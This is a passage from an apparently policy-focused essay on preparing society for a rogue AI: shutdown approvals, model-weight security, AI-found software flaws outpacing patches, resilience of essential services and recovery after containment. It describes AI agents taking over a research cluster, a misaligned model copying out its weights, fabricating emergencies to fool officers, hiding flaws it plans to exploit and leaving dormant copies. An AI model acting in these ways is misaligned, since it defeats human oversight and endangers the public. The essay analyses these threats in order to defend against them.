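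But the chances are unlikely to be independent, because one convincing fake emergency could fool all three officers. If the system has a 5% chance of inventing a story that good, its chance of fooling all three is about 5%, and adding a fourth officer barely changes it. The officers would need separate ways to check the facts, such as phoning a colleague at the substation. Extra approvals also slow everyone down, so it makes sense to require several people to start something dangerous but only one to stop it.

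*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes the use of several key-holders as the strongest part of the proposal. It cites experiments in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined superintelligence and often persuaded a human gatekeeper to release him. The gatekeeper sometimes won, which suggests that a chain of gatekeepers would do better than one.

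The commentary is much more critical of the other safeguards. Separating a network from the internet didn't stop Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, and human attackers have already beaten several of the defences on RAND's list. These failures are a strong reason not to assume that existing safeguards are good enough. They are a weaker objection to the underlying idea, because they usually come from people or faulty equipment, and neither gives an attacker a way around the mathematics.

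The commentary's objection about scale is harder to answer. Weapons, water supplies, vehicles and food production would all need protection, and repeated testing could take years. An AI system that invented a new weapon might not need to break into anything. Security based on hard limits therefore looks most promising for a short list of things that a rogue system must not control, where a few sealed devices and trained officers can guard every route to them. This approach depends on people choosing that list correctly during the preparation window.

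### Keeping model weights in

A developer's model weights also need to be secured, because the developer can't switch off a copy that has left its computers. Somani and colleagues include weight security in their recommendations on preparing for a loss of control.

The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker that a developer at that level could probably keep out.

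| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| SL5 | Those agencies' top-priority operations |

The report covers 38 kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

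Outsiders have little evidence about which level each developer has reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker says that this is "not publicly stated anywhere". He adds that some weights are still on researchers' own machines, though he expects developers to increasingly keep them inside data centres. The top level was still being defined this year. The first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared in May 2026, so no developer could have been audited against it before then.

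OpenAI's July incidents are a discouraging sign. The agents that took over a research cluster were in much the same position as a malicious insider, and SL3 is supposed to withstand insiders. But OpenAI may guard its weights better than it guarded that cluster.

A misaligned model already runs on the machines that hold its weights, so keeping outsiders away does nothing to stop it from copying itself out. Limiting how much data can leave the building helps, because the model must then either copy itself slowly or cause a disruption that people will notice. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte, the data centre normally sends customers 100 gigabytes a day, and the hardware allows no more than 110. A model that used only the spare capacity would need 100 days to copy itself out. One that used all the capacity would need about nine, but every customer would lose service on the first day.

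Compressing the file to a quarter of its size would cut the 100 days to 25. The limit also doesn't stop somebody from carrying a disk out of the building, or a model from sending short instructions to accomplices or other software.

Thieves may not need the weights if they can learn how the developer made the model. This knowledge is much harder to contain than the weights because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. RAND has proposed a matching set of five levels for protecting it.

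### Finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them

AI models can now carry out a whole simulated cyberattack unaided. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in the first half of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a multi-step attack on a simulated network in three of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two of ten, according to an opinion article in Transformer. Ten attempts each are too few to show which model is better. Developers have since released stronger models, so these results probably understate what is possible now. However, success in a simulation doesn't guarantee success against a real network with staff watching it.

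The same skill helps defenders find flaws before attackers do. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they could check their own software. Anthropic also used its models to search for flaws in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. The table shows Anthropic's totals for the open-source work. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the later ones come from the current version of the dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

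| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Open-source projects | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. The share of flaws that had been patched doubled, but the backlog tripled.

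The backlog probably contains many reports that don't need a patch. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an independent check. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had examined 34 by early November. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), 19 of the 34 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor ones. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but that figure includes flaws that were already reported or that maintainers are unlikely to fix.

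Anthropic's models also seem to exaggerate how dangerous the flaws are. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity has a commercial interest in the subject because he works for VulnCheck, which sells help with deciding which flaws to fix first, but his data came from Anthropic's public ledger.

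In November, Garrity found only 217 fixes in that ledger, while the dashboard showed 629. Infosecurity Magazine had received no comment from Anthropic when it published his analysis. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had already complained in June that something about the data was "fishy" and that Anthropic wouldn't release the details. Either count supports the conclusion that patching is far behind discovery.

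Maintainers are short of time. Anthropic reported in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly. In Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, the team behind OpenSSL, another security library, said its security inbox was receiving roughly 70 messages a month, up from about nine. Companies with paid staff can move much faster on their own code. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single release of its Firefox browser, and Anthropic says its customers used another of its models to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

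Publishing a patch can make customers who are slow to install it less safe for several weeks, because the patch shows attackers where the flaw was. In TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk*, an executive at the software company Red Hat estimates that the largest American companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw. In June, Anthropic's security team reported that Mythos Preview could turn recently disclosed flaws into working attacks within hours for about $2,000 each, according to Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*.

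There are now too many known software flaws for anyone to treat every one as urgent. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft issued nearly 1,100 fixes in November 2026, compared with about 100 a month in 2025. Of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued this year, only about 200 are on the US government's list of those that attackers are known to have used. A busy hospital could sensibly start with that list. The list is a poorer guide to what a rogue AI system would do, since such a system could find and exploit flaws that no criminal has used.

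### Does finding flaws help the defender?

An attacker may need only one unpatched flaw, so how much it helps to fix 90% of them depends on whether attackers and defenders find the same ones. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, its maintainers fix 900, and an attacker's tool finds 50. If the tool finds flaws at random, about five of the 50 will still be open. If it finds the same easy flaws that the maintainers' tool found, none of them may be open.

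Independent searches for software flaws do overlap. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, complained in May that different researchers were using the same AI tools to report the same flaws, and the developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, have seen similar duplicates. These duplicates waste maintainers' time, but they suggest that a patch often removes a flaw that somebody else's model would have found, and that an unpatched flaw is more dangerous for the same reason.

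Defenders will find a smaller share of the flaws available to an attacker if the attacker has a much better model. Defenders who search with last year's model may fix everything it can find and still leave a rogue system several flaws to choose from. They therefore need models close to the rogue system's ability, as well as people to act on what the models find.

### Who should get the strongest models first?

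Anthropic argues that early access should be restricted because defenders need a head start. In May it said that other companies would soon have similar models, and that no company, itself included, yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. If everyone got such a model on the same day, attackers could start at once while maintainers were still reading reports. When Anthropic made this argument, its partners had already found more than 10,000 flaws they considered serious. In June, *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations. The Fable 5 jailbreak later that month gave some support to Anthropic's doubts about safeguards.

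Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, argues the opposite in Transformer. He says openness has consistently favoured defenders because they are more numerous and better coordinated, and that the weakest point is underfunded code whose maintainers could use these models themselves. Comparable abilities are spreading to models that no government can withdraw. More than 80 security experts called the June order against Anthropic reckless for similar reasons. Krikorian has seen the benefits first-hand because Mozilla had early access, but Mozilla has its own engineers.

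The patching figures weaken both arguments. A head start helps defenders only if they use it to fix flaws, and most of the reported open-source flaws still had no known patch after more than five months. Restricting access to the models for longer would have achieved little without more maintainers. Giving everyone access would not have added maintainers either, and it would have given attackers the same list of unpatched flaws.

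Money and engineers would help under either policy. IBM and Red Hat have announced a $5 billion project with 20,000 engineers to find flaws and distribute tested patches, and the US government launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle in July to coordinate the work. Whoever reports a flaw could also send a proposed patch, though maintainers would still have to check it. Until these efforts catch up, releasing a strong model in stages seems better than either extreme, provided the first stage includes the volunteers who maintain critical code and each stage lasts long enough for people to install the patches.

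Restricting access to advanced AI models doesn't slow a rogue system, which already has its abilities, and could leave a water company defending itself with much weaker tools. This strengthens the case for giving defenders early access. However, if defenders use a misaligned model to search for security flaws, it could fail to report the ones it plans to exploit. Repeating the search with another developer's model would make those flaws harder to hide, especially if the two models were trained differently and couldn't communicate.

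## How society adapts, keeps essential services running and recovers

Even well-defended systems sometimes fail, and responders may have to switch off something that people rely on. The harm then depends on how well hospitals, water companies and shops manage without it. Bernardi and colleagues offer a framework for planning this kind of societal adaptation.

Harm from AI can be traced through five steps. A developer creates a capability (development), and other people get access to it (diffusion). Somebody uses it in a way that could do harm (use), something bad happens (initial harm), and wider damage follows (impact). If a system has escaped human control, there may be no user, and the third step is the system operating on its own.

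Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails to the staff of an arms manufacturer. The initial harm occurs when an employee falls for one and the criminal gets into the company's files. The impact comes later, when he sells a weapon design to a hostile state.

Governments and companies can intervene before any of the five steps. Changing what developers build or release affects the first two. Bernardi and colleagues call measures at the other three "adaptation":

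- Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or less attractive. The manufacturer could keep its staff's contact details private.
- Defence stops the use from causing the initial harm. The company could let very few people open the files, and only with a colleague's approval.
- Remedy limits the damage afterwards. The company could have stored false designs among the real ones, so that the buyer can't trust what he bought.

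Adapting also means repeating a cycle of identifying and assessing a risk, looking for possible responses and comparing them, carrying out the best ones, and measuring whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep doing this, whereas most of the writers on emergencies use it to mean the ability to limit harm and keep working.

### Losing control to AI decision-makers

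One of the paper's three examples is a gradual loss of control in which nobody intends harm. Institutions hand decisions to AI systems because the systems seem faster or better, until AI replaces company directors, policymakers or military commanders. The work becomes too much for people to check, so they use other AI systems to audit it.

In a hypothetical example of the framework, an electricity company lets an AI system decide which districts lose power when supply runs short (use). After a few years, nobody at the company can judge or overrule those decisions in time (initial harm). The system then cuts off a district where many people depend on medical equipment at home, and some of them die (impact).

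For avoidance, a regulator could forbid AI systems to make such decisions alone until trials have shown they are reliable, as regulators do with new medicines. For defence, the company could require a person to approve each cut, have auditors test the system's decisions, and have a second team try to fool the auditors. For remedy, a government agency could have the power to remove an AI system from a critical role, and companies could share failure reports so that others can recognise the same fault.

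The regulator would start the cycle by asking every electricity company how often staff overrule their AI system. Suppose the rate falls from 5% of decisions to 0.1% in a year. Either the system has improved or people have stopped checking it. The regulator considers requiring human approval or a monthly shift without AI, and tries the monthly shift at three companies. It records how long the staff take and how many mistakes they make during these shifts. If they are still slow after six months, it goes back to the list of responses.

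Human approval is the weakest of these measures. Someone who receives 300 recommendations an hour has 12 seconds for each and will approve nearly all of them. Bernardi and colleagues offer their examples as an aid to brainstorming and don't claim that any particular measure works. The remedy of removing the AI system is also available to an agency only if somebody else can still do the system's job.

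### Making a shutdown bearable

The same condition applies to every emergency shutdown. Gruetzemacher argues that leaders who know their country can bear the consequences are more likely to order drastic containment when it is needed. Preparation, like a fallback model, reduces the harm a shutdown does, so officials can act on weaker evidence.

His priorities are food, medicines and power, including natural gas in cold places in winter. The table lists typical preparations for these and two other services.

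| Service | What a shutdown would take away | Preparation | What runs out or limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | Electronic records, mains power | Paper forms, printed medication lists, generators | Fuel and staff time |
| Water | Remote control of pumps and valves | Operators on site who can work them by hand | Treatment chemicals |
| Food | Automatic ordering, card payments | Regional stocks, older ordering software, cash | Fresh food |
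| Medicines | Frequent deliveries from a few factories | Reserves at manufacturers and hospitals | Drugs with a short shelf life |
| Electricity | The control centre's view of the grid | Crews who can operate substations by hand | Experienced staff |

Manual operation has restored service after a real attack. In December 2015, hackers opened circuit breakers at Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, restoring power within about six hours. A company that had automated its substations and dismissed its crews could not have restored power this way.

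Large stocks are also practical. Finland stores enough grain for at least six months and requires drug companies to keep several months' supply of many important medicines. It built these reserves for wars and trade disruptions, but they would be just as useful if a government had to shut down the networks that supermarkets use to order food. Gruetzemacher says no state has acted on the research into feeding people after a global catastrophe.

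Preparations to keep essential services running depend on one another. A hospital's generator needs diesel, and the fuel company needs electricity to pump it and some way to take payment, so planners have to test several services together. Software kept in reserve for years will contain flaws that attackers know about, so it is safer on computers that stay disconnected until someone needs them. Staff also have to check occasionally that it can still read current records.

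### Outages at CrowdStrike and Microsoft

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. The update called for 21 inputs but the software supplied only 20, and the computers crashed (Khaleej Times, *Can businesses rely on cloud services after Microsoft's global outage?*, 2026). Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers were affected. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to start them one at a time in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file. Restoring about 99% of the affected systems took ten days. Parametrix, an insurer, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

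Microsoft's own failure in November 2026 is a closer match for a deliberate shutdown, because a service that millions of people used became unavailable. Its email service was down for 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026). The outage caused problems for hundreds of British hospitals, doctors' practices and community services, and disrupted urgent cancer referrals. Some hospitals cancelled operations, and some staff went back to paper records. Anderson Economic Group, a consultancy, estimated the losses at about $7 billion. That is one firm's early estimate, but it suggests that the $10 billion assumed earlier for closing several cloud regions is too low, because those regions carry far more than email.

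Organisations with a second way to communicate coped better. Lawyers at Ropes & Gray needed the firm's backup email system for 18 hours (Kell, 2026, *After a week of outages that put IT resiliency to the test*). British police lost some online reporting services and asked people with urgent concerns to telephone.

A routine safety measure helped cause the outage. About 15 hours earlier, Microsoft's systems had moved traffic from Teams onto the servers that handled email, and nearly 14% of those servers' capacity was already out of use. The extra load exposed a software defect that had gone unnoticed since July. As servers failed, their traffic moved to the others, and within two hours more than 80% had stopped responding, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. An AI company that moved every customer from a dangerous model to an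 older one at once could overload the older model in the same way. The company would need to test the switch at full load and decide beforehand which customers to move first.

Restarting was also difficult because servers that came back met a backlog of traffic and failed again. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that engineers had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the correction, restart it again and return it to the group. They worked through the servers in batches and restored traffic gradually.

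Both outages were easier to manage than a large containment measure would be, because almost everything else kept working. Kehoe (2026), in *Microsoft Outage Exposes Concentration Risks in Digital Infrastructure*, found no change in the speed of the wider internet at the worst point of Microsoft's outage. People could still make phone calls, pay for things and use another company's email. A national network shutdown would take away many of those alternatives.

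### How companies managed without Fable 5

The US government's order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, was a small test of how people cope when they lose a particular AI model. The immediate effect was limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days, according to TechTarget's *Anthropic models' foreign national ban exposes AI dependency risks*. Anthropic's other models kept running. Cosmic, a software company, says in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that it automatically moved its customers' agents to the older Opus 4.8 with "zero downtime". Cosmic was advertising its own service, though, and staying online doesn't mean the older model did the work equally well.

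NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* describes a much more disruptive event that affected thousands of businesses. However, the executive it quotes, Chandrakant Agrawal of the software company AppSquadz, speaks generally about what can happen when a company has redesigned its processes around AI, and doesn't name one that had to stop work. There is therefore little evidence of serious disruption. There is also little evidence that companies were well prepared, because few could have come to depend on a model in three days.

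Losing every model from one developer would be much harder to cope with, and many companies don't seem ready for it. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports a survey by Kiteworks, which sells security software and so benefits from alarming results. In the survey, 79% of 459 security and compliance professionals said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time. The article also warns that smaller companies are more likely to depend on a single model.

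After the order, the research firm Gartner advised companies to choose a fallback for each task according to its risk, and not to rely on Anthropic's automatic switch. This is sensible because an older model may be good enough to summarise meetings but not to check drug doses, where the best fallback may be a pharmacist.

The government restored access in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 again to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, TechTarget reports, while Fable 5 stayed blocked. Officials worked out that order of priority two weeks into the shutdown, but they could have a priority list ready before the next one.

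### Restarting after containment

Responders who have contained a rogue AI will be under pressure to restore services before they have removed the threat. Gruetzemacher points out that an AI that restarts may have learned from its failed attempt. If a contained AI is still running, it can also try to deceive or persuade the people trying to remove it.

Removing nearly all hidden copies of a misaligned AI is not enough if any one of them could restart the system. Suppose 1,000 computers each hold a dormant copy, and a search has a 99% chance of finding each one. On average, ten copies will remain, and the chance that none does is about 1 in 23,000. A second search that is equally good and fully independent raises that chance to about 90%. But a copy hidden well enough to escape one search will probably escape a similar one, so the second team should use different tools.

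Recovery can begin before responders finish searching for copies of the AI if some containment stays in place. Gruetzemacher suggests that responders who cut the power could disable the networks before restoring it. Hospitals would then have light and heat, and any surviving copies could not reach one another.

Gruetzemacher proposes a "safe mode" for restarting data centres but gives few details. In one possible version, each computer would start from a clean copy of its software on a disk that nothing can alter, with no network connection and no AI model loaded. Technicians would compare its stored data with a record made before the incident, then reconnect a small group of machines and watch it before adding more. Microsoft's engineers also restored their servers in batches, but a server that was still faulty failed as soon as traffic returned. A copy of the AI could stay dormant for weeks,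 so responders would have to watch for much longer and be willing to disconnect everything again.

Clean backups must be kept where an attacker can't reach them. When the NotPetya malware struck the shipping company Maersk in 2017, it destroyed nearly every copy of the directory that controlled access to the company's network. One copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had disconnected it. Maersk then reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. An offline copy costs little, so few companies should rely on luck to preserve one.

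Reinstalling software is not enough if an intruder has altered the permanent code inside a machine's components, because that code can survive when the disks are wiped. In 2023 the security company Barracuda told customers to replace hacked email-filtering devices, even if they had installed patches. Gruetzemacher thinks that replacing network and computing equipment would give almost complete confidence that a rogue AI was gone, but he doubts that any country would do it on a large scale unless the damage already approached an existential catastrophe. Replacement is more realistic for a few hundred critical machines, such as those that hold signing keys or control power stations, and operators could store spares for them now. The spares would have to come from a factory that the AI had not reached.

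Gruetzemacher adds that a good recovery should leave people free to change course. A government would not meet that standard if it restored services quickly by giving one company control of all the country's computing.

### Who pays for resilience

In 2024, Britain's AI Security Institute announced £8.5 million for research on "systemic AI safety", which includes protecting the institutions and infrastructure that AI affects. The first round offered up to £200,000 per project. In 2025, the institute and its partners launched a separate fund, initially worth £15 million, for research on aligning and controlling AI models.

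The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, promised far more in October 2025, when it committed $25 billion to health and "technical solutions to AI resilience". The announcement didn't specify how much would go to each, or when. Most of the foundation's wealth is its stake in OpenAI, so it has a financial interest in the success of a company whose AI could cause the harms it is paying others to prepare for. This conflict of interest makes the foundation a poor choice to decide which dangers deserve attention, though it doesn't make the money less useful.

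Other spending builds resilience without being labelled as adaptation, such as the $5 billion that IBM and Red Hat have promised for finding and patching software flaws. As a rough comparison, Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. The right share for AI could be higher or lower, but governments can't discuss it sensibly until funders report their adaptation spending separately.

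Most of the preparation would have to come from hospitals, utilities and ordinary companies, which have little reason to pay for it. In *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, Goldstein (2026), a former chief information officer of Chicago, writes that much spending on stability shows no return on any dashboard, because its return is "the bad day that doesn’t happen". He says companies have spent the past 18 months rewarding their technology staff for adopting AI quickly. A company's failure also harms its customers and suppliers, so the company bears only part of the loss. Finland deals with this by funding its emergency reserves through a small charge on energy.

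### Does preparing for failure encourage recklessness?

Developers may feel freer to risk an AI disaster if they expect society to withstand it. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to making models safer, but a company under competitive pressure could treat it as a substitute.

Road safety gives some reason to doubt that this effect would be large enough to cancel the benefit. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that people drive safer cars more dangerously. But *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay by one of the framework's authors, notes that road deaths began to fall around 1970 while the number of vehicles kept growing, and credits seat belts, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving. Drivers may have offset some of the added safety by taking more risks, but clearly not all of it.

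The comparison is too favorable to AI developers, though. A reckless driver risks his own life, whereas most of the harm from a dangerous model falls on people other than the developer that released it. So the objection is a good argument for making developers pay for preparations. A charge on frontier developers that rose with the risk of their models would give them a financial reason to be careful, and the money could buy generators and stockpiles. Regulators could also refuse to count other people's preparations as evidence that a developer's model is safe enough to release.

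Giving up on resilience would be a strange response to the objection, because it would leave hospitals less able to withstand an accident and would not stop developers from racing one another. The same preparations also help with power cuts and ordinary software faults, which will continue whatever AI companies do.

### When dependence makes a shutdown too expensive

Gradual dependence on AI, which Gruetzemacher calls "slow capture", is a more serious problem because it undoes the preparation. Backups such as paper forms and hand-operated valves are little help once nobody remembers how to use them.

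Under the rule for acting on weak evidence, closing several cloud regions at the assumed cost of $10 billion is worthwhile if the chance that the threat is real is above 2%. If growing dependence raises the cost to $100 billion, the threshold rises to 20%. At $500 billion it reaches 100%, and closing the regions is no longer worthwhile even if the threat is certainly real, although the government still has the legal power and equipment to do it.

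There are early signs that people's skills fade when they rely on AI. Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies at four Polish clinics in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025). Before the clinics introduced an AI tool that points out suspicious growths, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22% of the examinations they did without the tool. The study was observational, so something else that changed over the same months may explain the drop.

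Dependence can also grow without anyone deciding that it should. AtlantiCare, an American health system, keeps at least two backups for its clinical systems but had not classed Microsoft's office tools as critical. When those tools failed in November, work slowed and managers discovered how much they relied on them. Kell reports that staff's growing use of the AI assistant Copilot has led managers to consider more backups.

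An organisation could test how well it works without AI by planning an interruption. A hospital, for example, could run one ward without AI for a day every few months and measure the delays and mistakes. If the results get worse each time, it can retrain staff while some of them still remember how to do the work. Airlines similarly make pilots practise in simulators for failures that most will never face.

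Exercises in running without AI are expensive, and a hospital that skips them will look more efficient than hospitals that run them until something goes wrong. Regulators would probably have to make the exercises compulsory for essential services. They would also have to do it early, because once a hospital can't manage a day without AI, the exercise itself puts patients at risk.
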